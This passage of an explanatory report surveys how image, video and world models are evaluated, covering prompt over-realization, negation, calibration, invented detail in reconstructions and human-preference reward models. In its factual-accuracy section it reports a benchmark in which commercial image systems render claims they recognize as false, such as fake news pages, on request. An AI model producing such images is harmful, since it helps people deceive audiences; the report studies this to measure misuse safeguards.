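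The absolute rates should be treated with some caution. Outside the negation group, the researchers kept a prompt only if Gemini had already failed on it at least once in three tries. The real prompts avoid that problem, but only about 2% of a random sample of users' prompts involved any of the four situations. Claude Opus 5 labeled the images, and a human check of the real-prompt results lowered those rates to between 26% and 68%. Some of the "hidden" failures are also debatable. In one prompt, Tom reads a letter that says "I miss you", and an image counts as disruptive if it turns the page towards the camera. But someone who types out the words of a letter may well want to read them in the picture.

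To find out where the error arises, the researchers wrote a plain-mention control for each prompt, in which the object does belong in the scene, such as "The coach is standing next to a tiger". They then trained a simple classifier on the text encoder's output, which is all that the image-generating part of the model receives from the prompt. From the numbers for the word "tiger" alone, it could tell the original from the control 81% to 100% of the time for negations, thoughts and comparisons. For hidden objects it managed only 53% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. In three of the four situations, then, the information reaches the image generator, which mostly fails to use it. The generator gave the object's word 83% to 90% as much attention as in the control, and gave words like "no" and "imagines" less than ordinary words. (Attention is the weight that the network puts on each word, which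 is suggestive but doesn't prove what caused the error.)

Rewriting the prompt before generating the image helped mainly when the rewriter removed the object's name. The open models then wrongly drew the object in 2% of images, compared with 38% when the rewritten prompt stated that the object was absent. Qwen's own rewriter usually added such statements to negation prompts, and it raised Qwen-Image's failure rate on those prompts from 64% to 81%.

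These experiments are a good test of the claim that an image model treats its prompt as a description and not as a request. Captions mostly name what is visible, so if the claim is right, mentioning a tiger should make a tiger more likely to appear. The best evidence comes from an extra experiment in which the researchers added an explicit instruction, "No tiger should appear in the image" or its equivalent. For the open models, the object appeared in 85% of the thought-or-memory images with the instruction and 86% without it. For comparisons, it appeared in 66% with the instruction and 54% without it.

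This supports the claim that open models don't treat prompts as requests, but they don't handle them well as descriptions either. "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" accurately describes many photographs without tigers, and a model that had learned $p(x|c)$ well would often generate images without one. The open models treat the prompt more like a list of tags. Weak language understanding could produce the same results, and the study didn't examine the captions the models were trained on.

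In GPT-Image-1.5, by contrast, the added instruction reduced the object's frequency from 89% to 14% for thoughts and from 57% to 8% for comparisons. The product as a whole therefore responds to the request, but it rewrites prompts internally, so the improvement could come from the rewriter, the image model or both.

The automatic measures often reward over-realization. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same prompt and model, one over-realized and one correct. CLIPScore gave the over-realized image the higher score in 64% of pairs. VQAScore scored the correct image higher in 95% of the negation pairs but the over-realized image higher in 75% of the comparison pairs. Claude Opus 5 rated how well each image fitted its prompt and scored the correct image higher in 88% of pairs, but it had also supplied the labels, so this figure partly reflects its agreement with itself.

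### Negation

Elfatairy and colleagues tested negation with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to be present in both cases. Nine of eleven model versions did worse on the negated prompts. For color, accuracy averaged 85.0% when the prompt asked for a color and 31.3% when it ruled one out. For whether two objects were near each other, accuracy hardly changed (45.8% without negation and 43.2% with it). Because "non-red" allows nine of the benchmark's ten colors, a model that ignored the phrase would probably do better than 31%, so mentioning red seems to make red more likely. Prompts that left out the color would have settled this, but the study had none.

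*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of images, one from a prompt that asks for a thing and one from a prompt that excludes it. Both images in a pair used the same random seed where possible, so that only the wording changed. Human raters checked two open models and found the excluded thing visible in 87.3% of images. Only 0.5% of pairs were inverted, meaning that the thing appeared when the prompt excluded it and was missing when the prompt asked for it. GPT-Image-1.5 was about 3.5 times as sensitive to negation as the open models on identical prompts, but scored only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because the automatic scorer found far fewer clean successes than people did.

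Tests with simple negations may overstate how well the commercial systems handle negation. GPT-Image-1.5 failed on 2% of Huang and colleagues' templated negations but on 28% of negations from real users, who more often wanted the subject to lack a feature, as in "faceless" or "without laces".

### Following a camera path or an action

For a world model, the condition is a movement, and the usual test is to estimate from the generated frames how the camera moved. *WildWorld* (2026) uses two standard error measures. Absolute trajectory error is the distance between the estimated path and the correct one. Relative pose error compares the individual movements along the path, so it is better at showing where drift occurs.

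Models have no common unit of motion, so a key press may move the camera much further in one than in another. Benchmarks therefore often rescale the recovered camera path to fit the commanded one, which can hide changes of speed. *StrideWorld* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each model against its own first steps. The test holds a key for 16 steps, averages the movement over the first four, and uses that average to predict the rest. If the early steps average half a meter, the camera should be eight meters away at the end, and a camera that has gone only six has slowed down. In rendered test videos where the camera sped up by half, this method detected the change in 94% of cases, while an error measure with a fitted scale detected it in 43%.

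They applied it to 54,600 videos from fifteen open models. Most models moved in the commanded direction and kept a steady pace while one key was held. When the commands changed along a route, several models often stalled partway, and most completed routes ended away from the endpoint predicted from the model's own steps. Only the two models that adjust commands to the estimated depth of the scene usually ended close to that point. Testing one key at a time would have missed most of these problems. *WorldMark* (2026) adds measures of how quickly the view responds to a new command and how cleanly it moves along the commanded axis, and *WorldRoamBench* (2026) scores individual keystrokes separately from the whole path.

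A model can also render convincing motion while ignoring its input. For example, a driving model that always goes straight will look right on most roads. Changing only the action, while keeping the opening frames and the noise fixed, can reveal this. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) did this with steering and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the steering input and the sideways shift of the scene, against −0.18 for a simpler model. The shift was large enough to measure in only 18 of 40 scenes, but it was in the right direction in all 18. *OnlyAct* (2026) compares the generated frame with the real one under the commanded action and under other actions. If the match is equally good in both cases, the model is ignoring the action.

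### How many samples a claim needs

A single image with three giraffes instead of the four in the prompt doesn't show how often the model miscounts. Even 20 correct images in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Measured accuracy also depends on how many attempts are counted. A model that gets a prompt right 30% of the time will produce at least one correct image in four attempts 76% of the time, so evaluations should specify whether "accuracy" is the success rate per image or the rate of at least one success in several attempts.

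Checking a claim about the mix of a model's outputs always takes many samples. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the mix by generating many images per prompt, running a detector on each and counting the results. In its tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 60% of images of people "jogging" showed women, while about 80% of images of people "running" showed men.

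Suppose someone wants to know whether a 60% share really differs from an even split. With 20 images, 60% is 12 women, and an evenly split model would produce 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.6$, the number of images required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

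Comparing two models, one at 50% and the other at 60%, takes about 388 images from *each*, because both shares are then uncertain.

These numbers hold only if every label is right. In *DefaultShift* (2026), which audits what image models draw when the prompt leaves a detail open, automatic color labels were correct in about 91% of clear cases. If a program that sorts people into women and men mislabeled about 9% of each group, a true share of 60% would be measured as about 58%, and the number of images needed would rise from 194 to about 290.

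## Judging honesty in a model that asserts nothing

A picture can match its caption perfectly and still leave people believing something false. People would naturally call a chat assistant that misled them dishonest, which roughly means that it asserted something it took to be untrue. To judge an image model by the same standard, we first need to know whether anyone asserts anything with a generated picture, and if so, who.

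### Lying with pictures

On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper The Mirror printed an edited photo that showed Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing a different way. On many philosophers' definitions, the paper misled its readers but didn't lie to them, because lying requires saying something false in words.

The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn thinks that people can lie with pictures. Oxford University Press's *How pictures can lie* (2019) presents his argument, which starts with a conversation. Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party. He plans to go after his shift but doesn't want her to know. If he answers "I'm not going", he lies. If he answers "I have to work late", he only misleads her, and he can later point out, pedantically but truthfully, that he never claimed he wasn't going. The Mirror had no such defense. By printing the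 picture, it claimed that the two were about to kiss, and if it had later denied making that claim, the denial would have been clearly false. A newspaper can also mislead without lying, for example by using an unedited photo of two people facing each other to suggest that they were talking.

On this account, a lie is a communicative act in which someone intentionally commits to something they believe to be false, whether through words or pictures. Ordinary usage seems to allow for lying with pictures. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 people about insincere uses of words and pictures, and the answers indicated that people count some of the pictorial cases as lies.

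Some philosophers object that a hint can commit a speaker as firmly as a plain statement, so commitment can't be what separates lying from misleading. They say instead that a liar states or shows the false thing explicitly, whereas a misleader implies it. The dispute matters little for image models, because both accounts require someone who commits to a claim they believe is false.

People can also make false claims with accurate pictures. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, explain this by arguing that an assertion made with a picture can be indirect in its content or in its target (the scene it is about). Suppose someone posts an unedited photo of a street that flooded in 2015 and presents it as today's flood. The photo accurately shows the scene in front of the camera, but the claim is about today and is false. If the street has flooded again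 today, the claim is true, but using an old photo to make it is still questionable.

A generated picture of a flooded street isn't a photograph of a real scene, so it can be accurate or inaccurate only if the conditioning input or a user supplies a target to compare it with. The same file could go on the cover of a novel, in a talk on flood risk or in a fake news report, and only the fake report would make a false claim. Whether the file even depicts a street is open to dispute. In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) finds problems with theories on which depiction depends on somebody's intention, theories on which it doesn't, and the view that synthetic images depict nothing.

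### Whether the model makes the claim

Perhaps the model itself asserts something when it returns a picture. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They argue that language models that have only been pretrained fail the descriptive requirement, and that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but nobody can sanction them in the relevant way.

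Plain image generators don't make assertions either. Their training rewards resemblance to captioned photographs, cartoons and film stills, and preference tuning rewards pleasing people. Neither gives the model the job of describing the world. A weather model, or a model that reconstructs medical scans, arguably has that job, but it still can't be sanctioned for its errors. A viewer misled by a picture can't demand that the generator justify it or take it back. Tuning lowers the probability of outputs that score badly, which looks a little like punishment, but the developer does this before the picture is made.

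Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can assert anything. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues that whoever asserts something must be answerable for it, so a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if people accept responsibility for them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues instead that treating chatbots as proxies for people fails and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. *Chatting with Bots* proposes a middle category, "proto-assertors".

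These arguments are harder to make for an image generator. A chatbot can defend or withdraw its sentences when a user objects, but a plain image generator can only return another picture. Assistants that draw are a more difficult case. If an assistant writes "this is a water molecule" above a picture with three hydrogen atoms, the sentence specifies what the picture should show, so the picture is wrong in the same way a false sentence would be.

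A person can use the model to assert something. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a human. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) also attributes dishonesty to people, defining a dishonest act as one in which a person intentionally distorts the facts, as she understands them, to an audience she can reasonably foresee. A user who posts a deepfake as news fits this definition. So would a developer who tuned a model to hide the damage in pictures of a polluted river, hoping to fool the public. A plain generator doesn't fit, because it doesn't foresee an audience or intend to distort anything.

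So the model itself is probably neither honest nor a liar, but people can end up with false beliefs even when nobody has been dishonest. A teacher who believes the picture of the molecule with three hydrogen atoms might put it on a handout, and the students would learn something false even though the model asserted nothing. It would be unfair to accuse the teacher of dishonesty, and calling the model a liar wouldn't help anyone fix the error.

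### What a generated picture can tell people

Generated pictures carry some information about the world, so people can't simply ignore them as evidence. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) compares them with photographs. The philosopher Kendall Walton regarded photographs as "transparent", meaning that we literally see Abraham Lincoln when we look at a photograph of him. Walton's reason was that a photograph depends mechanically on its subject, whereas a painting depends on what the painter thought was there. If Lincoln had looked different, the photograph would have been different too, whatever the photographer believed.

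Magnus prompted Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat". The result had roughly Lincoln's face and something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. By Walton's test, the face is surprisingly similar to a photograph. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs of him that the model trained on would show this, and the nose in the generated picture would probably be different. Neither Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln nor the engineers' affected the face.

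Magnus distinguishes generated images from photographs by the kinds of mistake they invite. Walton noticed that people looking at things or pictures confuse houses with barns, which look alike, whereas people relying on written descriptions may confuse a house with a horse, because the words are spelled alike. Generated images are vulnerable to both kinds of error. When Magnus changed Lincoln's name in the prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs, but does not settle whether photographs are fully transparent.

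The pom-pom is more worrying in practice than the misspelling because nothing in the image shows that it, unlike the face, is based on the prompt and on pictures of other people rather than on Lincoln. Gallo (2026), in *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, draws on Roland Barthes's idea that a photograph certifies that something was there. A photorealistic generated image certifies only that something could be there. Gallo cites a study in which people misclassified 38.7% of images, and argues that people fail to recognize synthetic pictures precisely when these contain familiar people, cities and events.

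A useful test for alignment is whether people who rely on a model's pictures in the expected way would come to believe something true. What the pictures must get right depends on their use. A textbook picture should be factually accurate, a set of predicted videos should show each outcome in proportion to its probability, and a reconstructed scan should show what is in the patient.

### Factual accuracy where the condition calls for fact

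Factual accuracy is a sensible standard only when a request calls for facts, as a request for a diagram of a water molecule does and a request for a dragon does not. Measuring it requires knowledge from outside the prompt, such as the fact that a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms, which the request doesn't mention.

Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, checked generated images against facts from five science and history textbooks. Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts, most with a matching textbook figure. GPT-4o drafted five multiple-choice questions per prompt about facts the picture should show, and the students corrected them. GPT-4o then answered the questions by looking at a picture, and the I-HallA score was the share it got right.

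| Pictures | Science | History | All five right, science | All five right, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 3% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.40 | 0.58 | 8% | 11% |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 23% | 13% |
| Textbook figures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 52% | 53% |

The textbook figures in the last row should be close to perfect, so their scores indicate the size of the measurement error. The models' scores probably understate their usual performance, because the students generated ten images per prompt and model and put the one with the most obvious errors into the dataset. Agreement with the answers of 53 participants was high (a rank correlation of 0.95), but this was checked on only ten images.

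TrustGen, from 2025, has a "truthfulness" score for image models, but it measures how well the picture matches the prompt, which is condition-following. A picture that wrongly shows a molecule with three hydrogen atoms could score well because the prompt never gave the number. A picture that perfectly matches the prompt "the Eiffel Tower in Rome" would also score well, even though it shows something false.

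*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested image models' knowledge of 1,600 specific things, including dog breeds, buildings, dishes and famous people. Some of its 3,000 prompts named one thing, others showed that thing doing something or in a changed state, and the hardest combined two things. GPT-4o compared each generated thing with a reference photo and gave a point each for shape, color, texture and details. On the simplest prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2 out of 100 and DALL-E 3 scored 55.5, though DALL-E 3's test excluded people because of the model's usage policy.

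Two further experiments show that many of the errors came from missing knowledge of specific subjects. When the researchers replaced specific terms in 100 of the hardest prompts with general ones, such as "Basset hound dog" with "dog", Stable Diffusion 3.5's score rose from 65.0 to 85.3. The model could draw dogs but often got the breed wrong. A system built on Stable Diffusion XL scored 84.8 when given a reference photo, compared with 45.8 for the base model without one. But the share of images that correctly showed the requested action, attribute or scene fell from 65.8% to 50.8%, so improving factual accuracy can make a system worse at following the rest of the prompt.

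The models in both benchmarks date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are out of date. A newer benchmark, *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, October 2026), examines what current commercial systems do when the *condition* is false. The researchers collected 1,000 claims about real people, places and institutions that five annotators had confirmed to be false, 100 from each of ten areas such as elections, health and disasters. They then requested each claim in ten formats that people tend to trust, including newspaper pages, official documents and phone alerts. An image counted as successful misinformation only if GPT-5.4 gave it 5 out of 5 for conveying the claim accurately and completely.

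| System | Recognized the claim as false when asked | Rendered it fully on request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |

All four systems answered questions about the claims as well as drawing them, so they take instructions. The results don't transfer directly to a plain generator, which couldn't have produced the results in the middle column.

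The first two rows are the best evidence that image systems can be dishonest, but they show GPT-Image-2 rendering a claim, not asserting it, despite having something like a belief that the claim is false. An illustrator who draws a flat Earth for a client hasn't claimed that the Earth is flat. If the client passes the drawing off as a satellite photo, the client is lying, though the illustrator may have helped deceive others. The benchmark likewise measures whether a model helps people deceive others, so it is mostly a test of safeguards against misuse.

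Results varied a lot by format. GPT-Image-2 rendered 93.9% of claims as social media posts but only 23.9% as documentary photographs. Ye and colleagues interpret the low rate for photographs as stronger alignment. A simpler explanation is that a photograph has little room for text, and a claim about an interest rate or a vaccine trial is hard to convey completely without any. The same researchers also had each system check the claim before drawing it. This stopped 93.0% of attempts with Nano Banana 2 and 76.2% with GPT-Image-2, but only 35.7% with Grok Imagen 2.0, which had recognized fewer of the claims as false. This remedy isn't available for a plain generator. A faithful sample for "a newspaper page reporting that the election was canceled" is a page with a false headline, and making the generator draw something else would make it follow its condition less well.

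A test of a plain generator's factual accuracy should use true or neutral conditions, so that any errors come from the model rather than the prompt. It needs a list of checkable facts for each condition, drawn from a source other than the prompt, and several images per condition. Some real pictures should be scored in the same way to show the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

### Calibration

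Suppose two video models are given the same first frame, in which a ball is about to drop onto a peg. In reality, the ball goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. It goes left in 70% of the first model's videos and 95% of the second's. As with the pictures of nurses, each video may look realistic on its own, but anyone who watched 100 videos from the second model would think that the ball hardly ever goes right.

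The first model is calibrated, meaning that it generates each outcome as often as the outcome occurs under the same condition. The log score is a standard way to measure the difference. When the real ball drops, the model receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. If the model draws left with probability $q$, its expected score is

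$$S(q) = 0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The calibrated model's expected log score is $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 = -0.611$. The overconfident model's is $0.7\ln 0.95 + 0.3\ln 0.05 = -0.935$. A model that drew left half the time would score −0.693, so the overconfident model does worse than a coin toss, even though it favors the more likely side. The expected score is highest at $q = 0.7$, so a model can't improve it by exaggerating.

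Other scores reward exaggeration. Suppose an evaluator generates one video per real drop and counts how often the two match. The calibrated model's videos match $0.7\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.3 = 58\%$ of the time, while the overconfident model's match $0.7\times0.95 + 0.3\times0.05 = 68\%$ of the time. Guidance and preference tuning can both make a model overconfident in this way, and a robot that plans with such a model may not prepare for the ball going right.

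Video models don't output $q$, so a tester has to estimate it by generating many videos from the same first frame with different seeds and counting how often each outcome occurs. If none of 20 videos shows the ball going right but the real ball does, the log score is minus infinity, even though the model might have produced that outcome in the twenty-first. Adding a small amount to each count avoids the infinite score.

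Most real situations happen only once, so nobody can replay a particular street scene 100 times to find out how often the pedestrian steps into the road. Testers therefore pool many different situations. Among all the scenes in which the model had the pedestrian step out in about 30% of its videos, the real pedestrian should have stepped out about 30% of the time. However, if pedestrians step out in 30% of scenes overall, a model that ignores the first frame and always uses 30% will also pass this test. A model that can distinguish risky scenes from safe ones will get a better log score than that model.

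Weather forecasting has the most developed version of this practice, partly because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, is a diffusion model that works much like a video generator. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and twelve hours ago and generates the state twelve hours from now. It then feeds each output back in, so 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. Running it 50 times with different noise gives an ensemble of 50 possible futures. If 35 of them have rain in Paris on Thursday, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain.

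GenCast learned from about four decades of reconstructed past weather, with a denoising loss like the one used for image models. No separate term in the loss rewards calibration. The loss is lowest when the model samples from the true conditional distribution, but forecasters have to test whether a real model comes close enough.

For quantities such as temperature they mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happened, then

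$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

and lower is better. Suppose half the forecasts in an ensemble are for 10 degrees and half for 14, and the temperature turns out to be 12. Every forecast is off by 2 degrees. Two random draws differ by 2 degrees on average, half of which is 1, so the score is $2-1=1$. If all the forecasts had been for 14 degrees, each would also have been off by 2, but the score would be 2. The ensemble with varied forecasts gets credit for showing its uncertainty. It doesn't pay to add variety for its own sake, since forecasts that are further off raise the first term.

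Forecasters also check calibration directly by comparing the ensemble's spread with the typical error of its average. Over many forecasts the two should be about equal, and a smaller spread is a sign of overconfidence. Forecasters can also sort the 50 predicted temperatures and see where the real one falls. It should land in each of the 51 possible positions equally often, so it should be colder or warmer than every prediction only about 4% of the time. If that happens 15% of the time, the ensemble is leaving out futures that do occur.

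GenCast did well on these tests. On weather from 2019, which it hadn't trained on, it had a better CRPS than the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European weather center ECMWF, for 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its successor WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025, trains directly on the CRPS. Google reported that it outperformed the previous model on 99.9% of variables and lead times.

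Much of this would work for ordinary video. Any recorded clip supplies a first frame and a real continuation, so a tester could generate 50 continuations for each of several thousand clips and compare them with the real ones. However, video has no agreed list of outcomes. Temperature is already a number, but for video someone has to decide that "the pedestrian steps out" is worth counting and write a program that detects it reliably.

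### Invented detail in reconstruction

Some models reconstruct a detailed image from incomplete data. Super-resolution models turn a small image into a large one, and medical models produce an MRI scan from a fraction of the usual measurements, so the patient spends less time in the machine. These tasks have a right answer, because the image is of a real face or a real knee. But the input doesn't fully determine that answer, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about other faces and knees.

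The ball example shows why this forces a choice. If left is −1 and right is +1, a model that has to return a single picture of where the ball went gets the lowest expected squared error by guessing the average, −0.4, with an error of 0.84. But the ball is never at −0.4, and in a picture the average looks like a blur with a darker patch on the left. If the model instead draws a sharp ball on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30% of the time, every picture looks real. The ball is then on the wrong side 42% of the time, and each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the expected error is 1.68, twice as large.

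The doubling is general. Let $x$ be the true image, $y$ the measurements, and $\hat{x}$ an independent sample from the true distribution $p(x|y)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big\|x-\mathbb{E}[x|y]\big\|^2$$

because the real image and the sample each vary around the same average by the same amount. A perfect sampler therefore has twice the squared error of the blurry average. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues proved a related result in *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024). They defined the uncertainty inherent in a restoration problem and showed that a model whose outputs look perfectly real must have at least twice that uncertainty. They found the same trade-off when they compared existing super-resolution methods. Their advice to people who use such models is to put safety ahead of appearance where the two conflict.

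In medical imaging, the extra error can be a missed or false lesion. Suppose that, among patients with a given set of measurements, 10% have a small lesion that the measurements can't reveal. The average reconstruction shows a faint smudge for all of them. A perfect sampler shows a crisp lesion in 10% of scans and clean tissue in 90%, independently of which patients are ill. It misses 90% of real lesions, shows a false one in 10% of healthy patients and is wrong about 18% of patients overall, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Calibration helps when someone looks at many samples, but a radiologist who receives a single crisp scan can't tell that it was one draw out of many.

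The obvious way to check a reconstruction is to run it back through the measurement process and compare the result with the original data. This catches detail that contradicts the measurements but misses detail that can't be confirmed or ruled out from them. In 2020, people gave a pixelated photo of Barack Obama to an upscaling program called PULSE, and it returned the face of a white man. PULSE searched for a realistic face that matched the input when shrunk, so its output was consistent with the data even though it showed the wrong person.

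A better test starts with complete scans, so that the true images are known. The tester can discard most of the measurements, have the model reconstruct the images, and ask radiologists to count the structures that appeared or disappeared. The average error over all pixels isn't enough, because a lesion of 30 pixels hardly changes it in a scan of 100,000. It also helps to give the radiologist several samples, or a map of where the samples differ. In the example above, about two of 20 samples would show a lesion, which is a good reason to scan that patient again for longer.

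### Marks of origin

None of these tests helps a viewer work out whether a picture they find online came from a camera or a model. Content Credentials are meant to help with that. They are signed records, attached to a file, of what device or program made it and how people edited it. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, Canon added them to two professional cameras in 2025, at first only for registered news agencies, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attach them to images that AI has edited or generated. LinkedIn displays an icon on signed images, and TikTok uses the records to label AI-generated content. A valid credential gives viewers good reason to believe the recorded history if they trust whoever signed it. A missing one means very little, because most cameras don't add them and screenshots don't preserve them. A credential also doesn't show that a claim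 made with the image is true. If someone posts a signed photo of the 2015 flood as today's, the credential is still valid, though a viewer who opens the record may notice the date. Similarly, labeling a diagram as AI-generated doesn't help a student work out how many hydrogen atoms it should have.

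## Collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model

An image can match its prompt and show nothing false but still be ugly. Object detectors and lists of facts don't measure ugliness, so developers ask people to judge images. Because people can't rate the millions of images that a model generates during tuning, developers collect a limited number of judgments and train a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest.

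### From choices to a score

The usual procedure is to choose prompts, generate two or more images for each, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to their answers. Comparisons are easier to combine than marks out of ten, because two people who like an image equally may give it different marks. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and either picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt.

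To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two images for the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $a$ scores 1.5 and $b$ scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that raters will choose $a$ 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose $a$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater chose $b$, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training moves the two scores closer together. If 70% of raters prefer $a$, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$.

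This formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Raters compare only images made from the same prompt, never a picture of a dog with a picture of a bridge, so comparing scores across prompts is risky. Each image also gets a single score for all raters. If half of them strongly prefer $a$ and the other half strongly prefer $b$, the best-fitting difference is 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent.

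### Who rated what

The best-known public reward models were trained on the preferences of quite different groups of people. The figures for ImageReward and HPSv2 come from a comparison in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model of the same name.

| Reward model | Who judged | Number of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators | 137,000 comparisons |
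| PickScore | 4,375 users of the Pick-a-Pic app, rating images for their own prompts | 584,000 comparisons |
| HPSv2 | Annotators | 798,000 comparisons |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who passed a test of taste, plus users of the image generator Midjourney | 1.17 million comparisons |
| VisionReward | Trained annotators from a specialist company | 5 million yes-or-no answers about single images and videos |

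Pick-a-Pic's advantage is that its raters knew what they wanted. PickScore, a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues tuned on these choices, predicted users' preferences with 70.5% accuracy. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, managed 68.0%, and random guessing got 56.8% because the scoring gave partial credit for ties. The researchers call PickScore's performance superhuman, but note that the experts didn't know what the user had in mind. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most reward models reach only 65–70% accuracy, and questions how much a model can learn from the ratings about whether an image matches its prompt.

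To get cleaner data, HPSv3 screened its annotators and filtered their judgments. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair on its looks, its match to the prompt and its overall coherence, and the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. The dataset also includes about 58,000 good photographs to teach the model what a very good picture looks like. The filtering removes most disagreement, and Guo and colleagues object that unusual tastes would have shown up in precisely those disputed pairs. They also note that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40.

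All five were still in use in 2026. In a position paper that year, Guo and colleagues tested one image model tuned on PickScore and another tuned on HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2. They used HPSv3 and ImageReward as metrics and built an automatic judge from VisionReward's data. This is evidence of use in research, but it doesn't show what commercial products use. Companies can collect preferences from their own users, but such data rarely become public, which is why Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic.

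A reward model preserves the tastes of the period when its preference data was collected. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have marked down Manet's *Olympia*. PickScore has a similar but less dramatic problem, since its raters chose between images from generators of 2022 and 2023.

### Questions about video

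For video, Xu and colleagues had annotators assess 30,000 generated clips and 3,000 real ones. Their answers became 64 yes-or-no questions per clip, covering the match to the prompt, composition, lighting, sharpness, camera movement, whether objects keep their shape, how much things move, physics and safety. A vision-language model learned to answer the same questions. The researchers then asked people which of two clips they preferred, for 1,795 pairs, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to work out how much each answer should count:

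$$r(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer to question } i \text{ is yes}]$$

This makes it possible to see what the reward model rewards, which is hard to do with PickScore. The question "Is the object's movement completely realistic?" has a weight of 0.439. If two clips differ only in that answer, the predicted preference for the realistic one is $\sigma(0.439)$, or 61%. "Does it fully comply with the laws of physics?" has a weight of zero. One likely reason is that the vision-language model answered this question correctly only 37% of the time, so its answers were of little use for prediction. A question about whether the content belongs to the physical world has a weight of 0.394. All four questions about how much objects move also have zero weight, so the score doesn't directly penalize a clip in which hardly anything happens.

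The four safety questions also have zero weight. Their correlation with people's choices was exactly zero, perhaps because almost all the clips were harmless. For still images, the safety weights add up to only 0.027. If two images differed only in that one was seriously harmful, the formula would still predict that raters choose the harmful one 49% of the time.

None of the 64 questions covers whether the video responded correctly to a steering command or key press. These are text-to-video ratings, and a reward model for a world model would need ratings from people who saw the action as well as the clip.

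### What a comparison leaves out

Someone comparing two diagrams of the heart will probably choose the clearer one, and can't tell that its valves are in the wrong place unless they know some anatomy. HPSv3's annotators judged looks, match to the prompt and coherence, but not factual accuracy. Kirstain and colleagues would reply that image generation is arguably used mainly for fiction. That is a fair defense of using PickScore to guide fantasy art, but not of using it to tune a generator of textbook figures.

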